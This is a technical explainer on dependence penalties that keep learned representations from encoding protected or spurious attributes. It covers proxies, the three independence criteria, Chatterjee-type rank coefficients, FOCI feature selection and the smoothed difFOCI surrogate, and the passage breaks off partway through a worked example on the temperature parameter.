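# Penalising dependence between learned representations and protected attributes: how differentiable conditional-dependence measures work and which proxies escape them

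## What is a dependence penalty, and what would it mean for a proxy to escape it?

A dependence penalty is an extra term in the loss that a neural network minimises during training. It grows when the network's internal features carry information about a variable that should not influence the predictions, such as a person's sex or the background of a photograph. Researchers in algorithmic fairness use these penalties to keep decisions from tracking group membership. Others use them to discourage networks from relying on shortcuts, which are patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere.

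A network of this kind takes an input X, such as a loan application or an image, and computes a vector of numbers from it. This vector is the representation, Z, and its entries are the features. The network's final layer turns Z into a prediction Ŷ of the label Y. A is the attribute that Z should not depend on. It is often a protected attribute such as sex or race, but it can also be a spurious attribute, a variable that is associated with the label in the training data but should not drive the prediction. The mathematics is the same in either case. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) gives the texture of an image's background as an example of a spurious attribute, and also mentions the case where A records which hospital supplied the data.

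### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Suppose a lender has applicants from two equally large groups. Each file gives the applicant's postcode as north or south, and 80% of one group live in the north while 80% of the other live in the south. To avoid discrimination, the lender deletes the group column. Anyone with the postcode can still guess an applicant's group with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for a blind guess. If group membership helped to predict repayment in the old files, a network without the group column can recover some of that predictive information from the postcode.

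The postcode is a proxy, meaning a feature, or a function of features, that predicts A better than chance. The Illinois General Assembly has made it a civil rights violation for employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy more broadly, as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act".

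Banning one column removes only one proxy. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, points out that many features that each correlate only slightly with the group can together identify it well. For example, if 101 yes-or-no features each match the group 55% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote among them identifies the group correctly about 84% of the time, better than the postcode does. Images have no column to delete, and the same chapter cites work that predicted gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy.

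### The penalised objective

With a dependence penalty the lender leaves X as it is and changes what the network minimises:

loss = L_task(Ŷ, Y) + λ · D̂(Z, A)

L_task is the ordinary prediction error, and D̂ is an estimate from data of how strongly Z depends on A. The nonnegative weight λ sets how much D̂ counts relative to L_task.

Each training step uses a mini-batch of perhaps 64 applicants for whom the lender has X, Y and A. The network computes 64 vectors Z and 64 predictions. L_task compares the predictions with the labels, while D̂ compares the vectors with the applicants' group memberships and returns a single number. Backpropagation computes how the weighted sum of the two terms changes with each network weight, and the optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to lower that sum. Both terms affect the updates to the layers that produce Z, but only the task loss affects the final layer,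 because D̂ does not depend on that layer's weights. After training, the lender no longer needs A, since the network computes Ŷ from X alone.

A one-feature network shows how the penalty and the task loss oppose each other. The postcode and the group A are each coded as +1 or −1, and Z is w times the postcode, where w is an adjustable weight. The covariance between Z and A is (0.8 − 0.2)w = 0.6w. If D̂ is the squared covariance, the penalty is 0.36w², apart from sampling error, and its gradient pulls w towards zero. The task loss pulls w away from zero as long as the postcode helps to predict repayment, and training settles where the two pulls balance.

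A small penalty value means little unless one knows what affects the measure. At w = 0.1 the penalty is a hundred times smaller than at w = 1, yet the sign of Z still predicts the group with 80% accuracy, and the final layer can undo the shrinkage by multiplying by ten. The squared correlation stays at 0.36 for every nonzero w because it divides out the scale.

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020) write in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* that a large λ secures fairness but reduces performance, and a small λ does the opposite. In *FAIRRET*, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) call a penalty strict if it is zero exactly when the model meets the fairness condition. For a strict penalty, minimising the sum of the task loss and the λ-weighted penalty as λ goes to infinity is equivalent to imposing a hard constraint, where the task loss is minimised over fair models only. They also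 note that the penalty has a different purpose from ordinary regularisation, which aims at simpler models or better generalisation.

Some methods penalise dependence in the predictions instead of the features. The survey table in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists both kinds, from the gap between two groups' average predictions to distances between their distributions of Z. The choice matters when other people will reuse the features. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) observe in *FairNVT* that a classifier can pass the usual fairness metrics while its features still hold plenty of information about the attribute, which a later model built on them could use.

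### Three kinds of independence

D̂ measures distance from a particular form of independence. Marginal independence, written Z ⊥ A, means that Z has the same distribution in every group, so it carries no information about A. Conditional independence given the label, Z ⊥ A | Y, requires the same distribution across groups only among examples with the same value of Y. One can also condition on another variable W that the decision-maker considers a legitimate reason for differences between groups. If the final layer uses only Z, its predictions satisfy the same independence condition as Z, and each of these conditions on predictions is a known fairness criterion.

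| Condition on the features | Criterion that the predictions meet | In a yes-or-no decision |
|---|---|---|
| Z ⊥ A | Demographic parity | Equal acceptance rates in all groups |
| Z ⊥ A given Y | Equalized odds | Equal true-positive and false-positive rates |
| Z ⊥ A given W | Parity given legitimate variables | Equal acceptance rates among people with the same W |

Xu and colleagues treat the last row as the general case. An empty W gives demographic parity, and setting W to Y gives equalized odds. Their motivating example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate overall, but accounting for the departments people applied to changed the comparison. With department as W, differences that come only from the choice of department no longer count as unfair.

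A predictor can satisfy either demographic parity or equalized odds while violating the other. Suppose 60% of the lender's northern-majority group repay and 40% of the other group do. A perfect predictor, with Ŷ = Y, accepts 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. It violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points but satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no errors in either group. *Classification* describes the reverse case, in which a company hires from both groups at the same rate but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The acceptance rates match, but the error rates differ. Demographic parity also lowers the achievable accuracy whenever the groups differ in Y, which is one reason to prefer a conditional criterion.

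Conditional criteria are harder to estimate because, as Pogodin and colleagues explain, conditioning on Y splits the available data. A mini-batch of 64 spread over eight label values has about eight examples per value, and if Y is continuous, there may be no two examples with the same value.

### What exact independence guarantees

Marginal independence of the features is attractive because it makes every function of Z independent of A too. Let f be any function, from a linear layer to a much larger network. The output f(Z) falls in a given set exactly when Z falls in the corresponding set of inputs to f. If Z has the same distribution in every group, the probability of this is the same in every group, so f(Z) is independent of A. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) reaches this result through the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no computation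 on Z alone can increase the information it holds about A. No later model, however powerful, can then recover A from Z. With the lender's two equal groups, its accuracy stays at 50%. The argument also works within each level of Y or W, so the rows of the table apply to predictions as well as features.

When the two groups are equally large, the best possible guess of A from Z is right with probability (1 + g)/2, where g is the largest gap in acceptance rates that any yes-or-no rule based on Z can produce. For example, if Z is the postcode itself, the rule "accept the north" accepts 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The gap is 0.6, so the best guess is right with probability (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%. Guessing A from Z is little better than chance exactly when the gap is low for every possible classifier, so a low gap for one trained classifier proves little about Z.

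Training never reaches exact independence in practice, and Tang and colleagues note that it is hard to verify. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) gives an approximate guarantee by proving that an upper bound on the mutual information between Z and A also bounds the parity gap of any algorithm that relies only on Z. The bound does not cover a later model that receives the postcode alongside Z. Such a model can recover the group as accurately as before. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that no representation can ensure demographic parity for every classifier under all possible distributions of the data. The guarantee is therefore specific to one population, and a lender that moves into a new region has to check it again.

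### Why correlation is too weak

The simplest candidate for D̂ is the Pearson correlation, or the covariance in its numerator, but both can be zero even when Z depends on A. Suppose A is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, as a rescaled age might be, and Z = A². The means of A and AZ = A³ are both zero because positive and negative values cancel, so the covariance and correlation are also zero. Yet A determines Z, and Z determines A up to its sign. For example, if Z is 0.81, A must be 0.9 or −0.9.

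The lender's network could hide the postcode similarly. It could set Z to 0 for every southern applicant and to +1 or −1 for each northern applicant, depending on whether an irrelevant account number is even or odd. Z would average zero in both groups and have no correlation with A. But its absolute value would give the postcode, which would again predict the group with 80% accuracy. Any model that can compute an absolute value can use this code, though a linear final layer cannot.

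Experiments show the same division between linear and nonlinear models. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests Correlation Remover, a preprocessing method that strips linear dependence on the attribute from census features. The method worked best when the downstream classifier was linear, and less well when it was built from decision trees. Concept-erasure methods, which edit features during or after training to remove an attribute, have similar limits. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) tabulates seven earlier methods and finds that each guarantees removal only against a restricted family of models, such as linear or quadratic ones. KINDER's own guarantee covers all functions, but it assumes an affine model of how the attribute enters the features.

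People still use covariance mostly because it takes little compute. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) describes a baseline that penalises only linear dependence, and notes that a more flexible measure could detect what the baseline misses but would need matrices that compare every training example with every other. A better penalty needs a measure that is zero only under independence and that one can estimate and differentiate on a mini-batch. The Azadkia–Chatterjee coefficient T, which is built from ranks, is zero only under independence, and Lehman Pavasovic, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2025) supply a differentiable version in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning*.

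### Two ways for a proxy to escape

A proxy escapes the penalty when training ends with D̂ close to zero but some function of Z still predicts A better than chance. This can happen because D̂ is a poor estimate of the dependence criterion or because the criterion itself allows such prediction.

The estimate fails when it is low even though the dependence it should measure is present. Covariance fails this way in the account-number trick. A measure that is sound in theory can also fail if a mini-batch has too few examples to reveal a weak or complicated dependence, or if the differentiable formula differs from the quantity it stands in for.

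The criterion fails when the required independence holds but does not rule out the proxy. Suppose the lender decides that postcode is a legitimate ground for differences and penalises dependence between Z and A given postcode. The network can then set Z equal to the postcode. Z is constant among applicants with the same postcode, so the conditional independence is exact and the true penalty is zero, but the group can still be recovered from Z with 80% accuracy. Conditioning on the label has the same problem to a lesser degree. With repayment rates of 60% and 40%, the perfect predictor satisfies Z ⊥ A | Y, but anyone who uses it to guess the group is right 60% of the time.

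Larger batches and more sensitive measures can correct a faulty estimate of dependence, but they don't help the lender who conditioned on postcode, because that lender's estimate was already correct.

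## How does a rank-based coefficient measure dependence, with and without a third variable?

Suppose the lender lines up its applicants in order of a single feature. Neighbours in the line will usually belong to the same group if the feature reveals group membership, and will be no more alike than any other two applicants if it reveals nothing. Chatterjee's coefficient, ξ, is based on this comparison. Chatterjee (2019) proposed it for a pair of single variables in *A new coefficient of correlation*. In *A simple measure of conditional dependence*, Azadkia and Chatterjee (2019) extended it to a vector of features and to dependence given a third variable, and the result is called the Azadkia–Chatterjee coefficient, T. Dette, Siburg and Stoimenov had already defined the quantity that ξ estimates for continuous variables in 2013, as Azadkia and Dette (2026) point out in *Kernel estimation of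 Chatterjee's dependence coefficient*.

### What ξ and T measure

Take a numerical attribute such as age, choose a threshold t, and code each applicant 1 if A is at least t and 0 otherwise. This yes-or-no answer has some variance across applicants. For someone who knows Z, the probability of a yes changes from one value of Z to another, and the variance of that probability is the part of the answer's variance that Z explains. ξ averages the explained variance over thresholds and divides it by the average total variance:

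ξ(A, Z) = ∫ Var(P(A ≥ t | Z)) dμ(t) / ∫ Var(1{A ≥ t}) dμ(t)

Here 1{A ≥ t} is 1 if A ≥ t and 0 otherwise, and μ is the distribution of A, so thresholds near many people's values count for more. The variable to be predicted comes first in the brackets, although Chatterjee's papers put it second when writing ξ. If Z is a vector, the same formula gives T(A, Z).

With a third variable, such as the label, the comparison takes place among people who share its value:

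T(A, Z | Y) = ∫ E[Var(P(A ≥ t | Z, Y) | Y)] dμ(t) / ∫ E[Var(1{A ≥ t} | Y)] dμ(t)

The denominator is the variance that remains after conditioning on the label, and the numerator is the part of that variance that Z explains. Any other variable or vector can take the place of Y.

Azadkia and Chatterjee prove that T(A, Z | Y) lies between 0 and 1, provided A is not a function of Y alone. It is 0 exactly when Z ⊥ A | Y, and 1 exactly when A is a function of Z and Y together. If everyone who repaid belonged to one group and everyone who defaulted to the other, A would be constant within each label, so the denominator would be zero and T would be undefined. No measure could meet both the 0 and 1 conditions in this case, because a constant is both independent of Z and a function of Z. Without a third variable, the theorem concerns marginal independence and requires only that A is not constant.

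Half of the theorem is easy to check. If A is independent of Z, the probability of a yes does not change with Z, so the numerator is zero. If Z determines A, that probability is always 0 or 1 and matches the answer, so the ratio is 1. It is harder to show that T = 0 implies independence. When the numerator is zero, P(A ≥ t | Z) must be constant in Z for almost every threshold t drawn from the distribution of A. Azadkia and Chatterjee show that it is then constant for every threshold. Together these probabilities determine the distribution of A given Z, so A is independent of Z.

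Ansari and Fuchs (2022) show in *A simple extension of Azadkia & Chatterjee's rank correlation to multi-response vectors* that T(A, h(Z)) ≤ T(A, Z) for every function h, so processing the features further cannot raise the score. The two sides are equal if h is invertible, so a network cannot lower T by shrinking its features, although it could lower the squared covariance that way.

### Estimating the coefficients from ranks

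To estimate ξ from n people, one sorts them by Z, breaking ties at random. Let r_i be the number of people whose A is no larger than that of the i-th person in line, and l_i the number whose A is no smaller. The estimate is then

ξ_n = 1 − n Σ |r_{i+1} − r_i| / (2 Σ l_i (n − l_i))

Suppose six people have a yes-or-no attribute A, in the order 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Those with A = 0 have r = 3 and l = 6, and those with A = 1 have r = 6 and l = 3. The rank r changes once, by 3, so the numerator is 6 × 3 = 18. People with A = 0 add nothing to the denominator because n − l is zero, and the other three add 3 × 3 = 9 each, so the denominator is 2 × 27 = 54. This gives ξ_n = 1 − 18/54 = 0.67. In the order 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the rank changes by 3 five times, so the numerator is 6 × 15 = 90 and ξ_n = 1 − 90/54 = −0.67.

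For two equal groups, the formula reduces to ξ_n = 1 − 2J/n, where J is the number of times the group changes along the line. Perfectly separated groups still have one change, so their ξ_n is 1 − 2/n, which is 0.67 for six people and 0.97 for a mini-batch of 64. If the order is random, J averages n/2 and ξ_n averages exactly 0. Orders with more than n/2 changes give negative values, even though the population quantity is never negative. When A has no ties, Chatterjee gives the maximum as (n − 2)/(n + 1), or about 0.86 for 20 people.

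The alternating order scores badly partly because six people are too few to show the pattern. Suppose the attribute alternates in six stripes along the feature's range, and the lender samples 100 people from each stripe. J is still 5, but n is 600, and ξ_n rises to 0.98.

Chatterjee (2022), in *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association*, sketches why comparing neighbours gives the right value in large samples. Two neighbours have almost the same Z, so their attributes behave like two independent draws from the same conditional distribution. With two equal groups and p = P(A = 1 | Z), the draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so 1 − 2J/n approaches 1 − 4E[p(1 − p)]. Since p averages 1/2, E[p(1 − p)] equals 1/4 − Var(p), and the limit is 4Var(p). This is the variance of p divided by the variance of A, as in the population formula.

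A vector of features has no natural order to sort by, so Azadkia and Chatterjee use nearest neighbours instead. For each person i, let N(i) be the person with the closest Y, and M(i) the person with the closest Y and Z taken together, in Euclidean distance and with ties broken at random. With R_i as the rank of person i's attribute, counted like r_i above, the estimate is

T_n(A, Z | Y) = Σ (min{R_i, R_M(i)} − min{R_i, R_N(i)}) / Σ (R_i − min{R_i, R_N(i)})

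The smaller of two ranks tends to be higher when the two ranks agree. The numerator therefore measures how much closer the attributes become when people are matched on features as well as label, and the denominator measures how much closer they could have become.

For a yes-or-no attribute, T_n can be computed by counting. Suppose a mini-batch contains 32 people with A = 1. For 18 of them, the neighbour by label also has A = 1. When neighbours are matched on both label and features, this number rises to 25, so T_n = (25 − 18)/(32 − 18) = 0.5. If the label is also yes-or-no, N(i) is a random person with the same label.

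Without a third variable, M(i) is the nearest neighbour in Z alone. With L_i counted like l_i, the estimate is

T_n(A, Z) = Σ (n · min{R_i, R_M(i)} − L_i²) / Σ L_i (n − L_i)

If the first six people form two separate clusters, this estimate is exactly 1, because each person's nearest neighbour belongs to the same group as they do. ξ_n is below 1 because it also compares the two people on either side of the gap between the clusters.

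Both estimators converge to their population values without assumptions about the shape of the distributions. They have no tuning parameters, and for a fixed number of features the computing time grows as n log n. The units of the features matter because rescaling one feature changes which points are near each other, and Azadkia and Chatterjee recommend standardising the features in their feature-selection method. The estimators' main drawback is low power against weak dependence. *On Azadkia-Chatterjee's conditional dependence coefficient* (Shi, Drton and Han, 2021) analyses this problem for T_n.

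Conditioning on a third variable can reveal dependence as well as remove it. In one simulation, Azadkia and Chatterjee draw U and Z independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and let A be the fractional part of U + Z. Z alone carries no information about A, but U and Z together determine it, so T(A, Z) = 0 and T(A, Z | U) = 1. In about 95% of the runs with 1,000 samples, T_n(A, Z) was between −0.07 and 0.07, and T_n(A, Z | U) was between 0.88 and 0.94, somewhat below its true value of 1.

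### Yes-or-no attributes

If A takes only the values 0 and 1, the population formula becomes much simpler. Every applicant satisfies A ≥ 0, so the threshold t = 0 adds no variance to either integral. At t = 1 the coded answer is A itself. Both integrals give this threshold the same weight, which cancels:

T(A, Z) = Var(P(A = 1 | Z)) / Var(A)

With the lender's postcode as Z, P(A = 1 | Z) is 0.8 in one half of the population and 0.2 in the other. The variance of P(A = 1 | Z) is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance of A is 0.25, so T = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. This equals the squared correlation because the postcode has only two values. If the network hides the postcode with the account-number code, the correlation is zero, but P(A = 1 | Z) still takes the same two values, so T stays at 0.36.

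With a third variable, Azadkia and Chatterjee find by the same calculation that T is the partial R², the share of the remaining variance in A that Z explains. For an attribute with more values, T is a weighted average of such shares, one for each threshold. Huang, Li and Wang (2026) offer another interpretation of T in *A multivariate extension of Azadkia-Chatterjee's rank coefficient*. If A follows a function of Z with probability η and is otherwise drawn independently of Z from the same overall distribution, then T = η². In the postcode example, η = 0.6 because the postcode fixes the group for 60% of people. Half of the remaining 40% match it by chance, so the postcode matches the group for 80% of people overall.

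The conditional coefficient is a rescaled difference between two unconditional ones:

T(A, Z | Y) = [T(A, (Z, Y)) − T(A, Y)] / [1 − T(A, Y)]

If the repayment rates are again 60% and 40%, and repayment is unrelated to postcode within each group, the label alone gives T(A, Y) = 0.1²/0.25 = 0.04. Label and postcode together give 0.377, so T(A, Z | Y) = 0.337/0.96, or about 0.35. Accounting for repayment therefore hardly reduces the measured dependence of group on postcode.

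### How much accuracy a given T allows

For two equal groups, T limits how well any classifier can recover A from Z. Write p for P(A = 1 | Z) again. The best guess picks the likelier group and is right with probability 1/2 + |p − 1/2|, so the best overall accuracy is 1/2 + E|p − 1/2|. An average absolute deviation cannot exceed the standard deviation, which here is √Var(p) = √(T/4). Therefore

best accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √T/2

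The best accuracy is also at least 1/2 + T/2. Since |p − 1/2| is at most 1/2, its average is at least twice the average of its square, or 2 × T/4 = T/2.

| T(A, Z) | Lowest possible value of the best accuracy | Highest possible value of the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 50.02% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 55% |
| 0.04 | 52% | 60% |
| 0.09 | 54.5% | 65% |
| 0.36 | 68% | 80% |

A classifier can reach 60% accuracy even when T is 0.04, a value that looks negligible. The perfect repayment predictor has this T and reaches that upper limit. The lower limit is 52%, which applies when the features identify 4% of people with certainty and reveal nothing about the rest. T is the same in both cases, although they may matter very differently to the people concerned. T must be no larger than 0.0004 to guarantee that no classifier exceeds 51% accuracy.

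The same bound limits g, the largest possible gap in acceptance rates between the groups. For groups of equal size, the best accuracy is (1 + g)/2, so g is at most √T. If one group makes up a share π of the population, the same reasoning gives a limit of √T / (2√(π(1 − π))). At T = 0.04, the limit is 20 percentage points for equal groups but 33 when one group is 10% of the population. A single threshold for T is therefore more lenient when one group is small.

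### Which variable should come first?

ξ and T are asymmetric by design, because A can be a function of Z without Z being a function of A. Chatterjee's most striking example is Francis Galton's data from 1875 on the sizes of peas in 700 pairs of mother and daughter plants. The coefficient is about 0.11 for predicting the daughter's size from the mother's, but 0.92 for predicting the mother's from the daughter's. In the data, each daughter size occurs with only one mother size, while each mother size occurs with many daughter sizes. Chatterjee suspects a quirk in how people collected or recorded the measurements.

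A penalty against leaks should put the attribute first, as in T(A, Z), because the concern is whether someone could predict A from Z. Suppose Z is uniform between 0 and 1, and A records whether Z is above 0.5. Then Z determines A, so T(A, Z) = 1. Knowing A only narrows Z to half of its range, and T(Z, A) = 0.5. Both orders give 0 when A and Z are independent, but the reversed order understates this leak by half.

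Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues also put the attribute first in their penalty, a smooth version of T(A, Z). They propose maximising a separate objective, T(Y, Z | A), so that the features predict the label beyond what the attribute already gives. Maximising it does not by itself remove A from the features. Adding a copy of A to Z leaves the population value of T(Y, Z | A) unchanged, because the calculation already takes A as known. T(A, Z | Y) measures leakage within each label.

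### Choosing features with FOCI

Azadkia and Chatterjee developed T partly to choose input variables for prediction. Their method, Feature Ordering by Conditional Independence (FOCI), starts with the variable that has the highest T_n with the response. It then repeatedly adds the variable with the highest T_n given those already chosen, and stops when the best remaining value is zero or less. Using A as the response instead of the label would turn FOCI into a search for a set of proxies for A.

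With high probability in large samples, the chosen set is provably sufficient, meaning that the response is independent of all the other variables given the chosen ones. The proof assumes some smoothness and that, for every insufficient set, adding some single variable improves prediction by a fixed amount. It does not guarantee that the chosen set is small.

In one simulation the response was X₁X₂ + sin(X₁X₃), with 1,000 candidate variables and 2,000 samples. FOCI found exactly the right three variables more than 90% of the time, while the lasso and other methods based on linear models almost never did. On three real datasets the authors fitted random forests, which average many decision trees, to FOCI's selection and to the full set of variables:

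| Dataset | Variables chosen | Squared error with chosen variables | Squared error with all variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 14 of 57 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 5 of 64 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Song release years | 17 of 90 | 88.085 | 87.260 |

FOCI's weakness is that it adds one variable at a time. If the response is the fractional part of U + Z, neither variable helps alone, so FOCI may stop before choosing either. Azadkia and Chatterjee suggest adding two or more variables at each step when computing time allows.

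Chatterjee's survey describes a case with four features that are each independent of a pair of numbers but together determine both. With 1,000 samples, Chatterjee used a version of ξ for vectors and obtained an average of 0.001 for one of the features alone and 0.581 for all four together. A lender that checked its features one by one would find no proxy in such a case, but a penalty on T(A, Z) covers the whole vector.

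### Several attributes at once

T as defined so far needs a response whose values can be ordered, which is awkward for an attribute such as race. Chatterjee notes that the categories can be numbered arbitrarily, and that 0 and 1 keep their meaning under any numbering. Intermediate values, however, depend on the numbering. With three equally common categories and a Z that reveals only whether a person belongs to one particular category, T is 0.625 if that category has the lowest number and 0.25 if it has the middle one. Giving each category its own yes-or-no indicator avoids the arbitrary order but turns A into a vector.

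A lender that wants to protect both sex and race also has a vector of attributes. Ansari and Fuchs point out that computing one coefficient per attribute and averaging them can give zero even when dependence is present. Let A₁ and A₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let Z be 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Z carries no information about either attribute alone, so both coefficients and their average are zero. But knowing Z narrows the four possible combinations of attributes to two.

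Ansari and Fuchs solve this by taking the attributes one at a time. They measure how much Z helps to predict A₁, then how much it helps to predict A₂ once A₁ is known, and divide the sum by its largest possible value. In the coin example, Z doesn't help to predict A₁ but fully determines A₂ once A₁ is known, so the result is 1/2. The result generally depends on the order of the attributes, but one can average over all orders.

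Huang and colleagues set a threshold for each attribute and consider whether a person reaches all of them at once. The coefficient can still miss dependence if one draws the thresholds jointly from the distribution of A, as the original formula suggests. In their counterexample, two attributes fill a triangle, with extra probability along its sloping edge, and Z affects only where on that edge the extra probability lies. When the thresholds are set at a point in the triangle, the region where both are reached contains at most one point of the edge, so the coefficient is zero.

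They fix this by drawing each threshold independently from the distribution of its own attribute. Some pairs of thresholds then fall outside the triangle, where the difference is detectable. The coefficient is again 0 exactly under independence and 1 exactly when Z determines all the attributes, and a conditional version has the corresponding properties. To estimate the coefficient, one shuffles each attribute's column separately and uses the shuffled rows as thresholds.

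The two extensions put the same dependence on different scales. In the coin example, Huang and colleagues' coefficient is 1/11, or about 0.09, while Ansari and Fuchs's is 1/2, so a tolerance chosen for one does not apply to the other. Huang and colleagues' estimator has the faster convergence guarantee when there are at least two features and two attributes. The guarantee still weakens as the number of features grows, because nearest neighbours are farther apart in higher dimensions.

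## How is the coefficient made differentiable, and what does the smoothing change?

To use T as a penalty, the lender needs to know how a small change in the features would change the estimate T_n. Usually T_n would not change at all, because it depends on the features only through the choice of each person's nearest neighbour, and that choice stays the same until somebody else comes closer.

As any weight of the network varies, T_n changes only in jumps. Its slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so gradient descent gets no direction from it. Suppose a mini-batch has 32 people from each group, and one applicant with A = 1 has a nearest neighbour from the same group at distance 1 and a next nearest from the other group at distance 1.1. If the applicant moves 0.02 towards the second person, T_n does not change. If the applicant moves far enough for that person to become the nearest,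 that change alone lowers T_n by 0.06. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for ranking in general, whose derivatives are "null or undefined". The ranks of A cause no trouble in T(A, Z), because A is data and stays fixed during training.

### The difFOCI surrogate

In difFOCI (differentiable FOCI), Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues replace the single nearest neighbour with a weighted average over the whole mini-batch. For T(A, Z), the method works as follows.

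1. Compute the Euclidean distance d_ij between the features of every two people i and j.
2. Add a very large number to the diagonal of this distance matrix, so that nobody counts as their own neighbour.
3. Turn each row into weights that sum to 1, using a softmax with inverse temperature β: u_ij = exp(−βd_ij) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−βd_ik). Closer people get larger weights.
4. Average the attribute ranks with these weights: R̃_i = Σ_j u_ij R_j.
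5. Put R̃_i where the neighbour's rank R_M(i) stood:

T_{n,β}(A, Z) = Σ (n · min{R_i, R̃_i} − L_i²) / Σ L_i (n − L_i)

The conditional version applies the softmax twice, once to distances in Y alone and once to distances in Y and Z together. Both versions compare every pair of people, so computation grows as n² instead of n log n. The difference matters little in a mini-batch.

For a yes-or-no attribute the formula simplifies. Let π be the share of the mini-batch with A = 1, and let w̄ be the average total weight that these people place on one another. Substituting the ranks gives

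T_{n,β}(A, Z) = (w̄ − π) / (1 − π)

When the groups are the same size, this is 2w̄ − 1. Minimising it pushes people with A = 1 away from each other in feature space and pulls them towards everyone else. Those others contribute only a constant to the sum, although their positions still affect the weights.

The training loss is the task loss plus λ · T_{n,β}(A, Z), with Z taken just before the final layer. The penalty appears as T(A, Z | A) in the paper's main text, but conditioning on the attribute itself would make the denominator zero. The appendix pseudocode uses the unconditional T(A, Z).

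### The order of the limits

The paper's convergence theorem holds whenever A is not a function of the conditioning variable, and it has two limits:

lim_{n→∞} lim_{β→∞} T_{n,β} = T, with probability 1

As β grows with the sample held fixed, all the weight moves onto the nearest neighbour and T_{n,β} converges to the unsmoothed T_n. Azadkia and Chatterjee's theorem then shows that T_n converges to T as the sample grows. The theorem covers only the unsmoothed T_n, so it guarantees nothing about the surrogate at a fixed β, such as the β = 5 that Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues use in training.

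The surrogate takes the minimum after averaging the ranks instead of before, which can make it nonzero even when the attribute is independent of Z. When a numerical attribute without ties, such as exact age, is independent of Z and β is held fixed, each weighted average covers more people as n grows, so R̃_i/n tends to 1/2 for everyone. The scaled ranks R_i/n are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of min{R_i/n, 1/2} is 3/8. The L² term averages 1/3 and the denominator 1/6, so the surrogate tends to (3/8 − 1/3)/(1/6) = 0.25 for every β, although the true T is 0. A surrogate value of zero therefore no longer indicates independence for age. The discrepancy disappears for a yes-or-no attribute, where the surrogate is linear in the weights.

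A fixed β also blurs the attribute over a distance of roughly 1/β in feature space. The 2025 paper *On the epsilon-delta Structure Underlying Chatterjee's Rank Correlation* interprets the coefficient as the limit of local averaging as the averaging radius ε goes to zero. This helps explain what a fixed β loses, since at β = 5 the radius stops shrinking at about 0.2. Suppose two groups alternate in stripes of width h along a single feature, with many people in every stripe. Z determines A, so T = 1, but the surrogate tends to 1 − tanh(βh/2)/(βh/2) if we ignore the ends of the range. At β = 5 this is 0.61 for stripes of width 1 and only 0.02 for width 0.1.

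Smoothing need not weaken the measure. Azadkia and Dette study an estimator of the same coefficient that also averages over nearby points, but differs from difFOCI in three ways. It measures nearness in ranks, so units do not matter. Its bandwidth, the width of the averaging window, shrinks as the sample grows. And before testing for independence, they subtract the estimator's exact mean under independence, which is not zero. For normally distributed data, the resulting test can detect correlations that shrink almost as fast as n^(−3/8), while the test based on Chatterjee's original estimator cannot detect correlations that shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Of these differences, the subtraction would matter least to a penalty, because subtracting a constant does not change the gradient.

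The unsmoothed T_n is also an inexact standard for judging the surrogate. Dette and Han (2026), in *Efficient estimation of measures of functional dependence*, point out that rank and nearest-neighbour estimators can have substantial bias when the variables are dependent, because a person's nearest neighbour does not have quite the same features. The bias can shrink more slowly than the random error, especially with more than three features, and a neural network usually has hundreds. To get valid confidence intervals, they estimate the conditional distributions on one part of the data, correct the result on the rest, and rotate the parts. Using this method as a penalty would require refitting those distributions as the features change.

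### What happens as β varies

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues tested how much the choice of β matters on two image benchmarks. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and cats appear more often indoors and dogs outdoors. The background is the spurious attribute in both. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and background. The figures are percentages for ordinary training plus the penalty.

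| β | Waterbirds, average accuracy | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 97.1 | 61.0 | 81.1 |
| 0.001 | 97.0 | 62.3 | 81.2 |
| 1 | 94.2 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 93.7 | 85.7 | 83.1 |
| 100 | 94.6 | 85.7 | 83.1 |
| 100,000 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 97.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 |
| No penalty | 97.3 | 60.0 | 80.9 |

The setting hardly matters between 1 and 100. Towards the extremes outside that range, both accuracies on Waterbirds return to roughly their values without the penalty. According to the paper, extreme values turn the surrogate into a constant, either because the softmax becomes uniform or because its gradients vanish.

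If the applicant with neighbours at distances 1 and 1.1 has no others nearby, the weight on the same-group neighbour, who is the nearer one, is u = 1/(1 + exp(−0.1β)) for any β. A small change in either distance changes this weight at the rate βu(1 − u).

- At β = 0.00001, u is 0.5 to six decimal places and the rate is 0.0000025. Everyone counts equally, so moving people hardly changes the average.
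- At β = 5, u is 0.62 and the rate is 1.2.
- At β = 100, u is 0.99995 and the rate has fallen to 0.0045.
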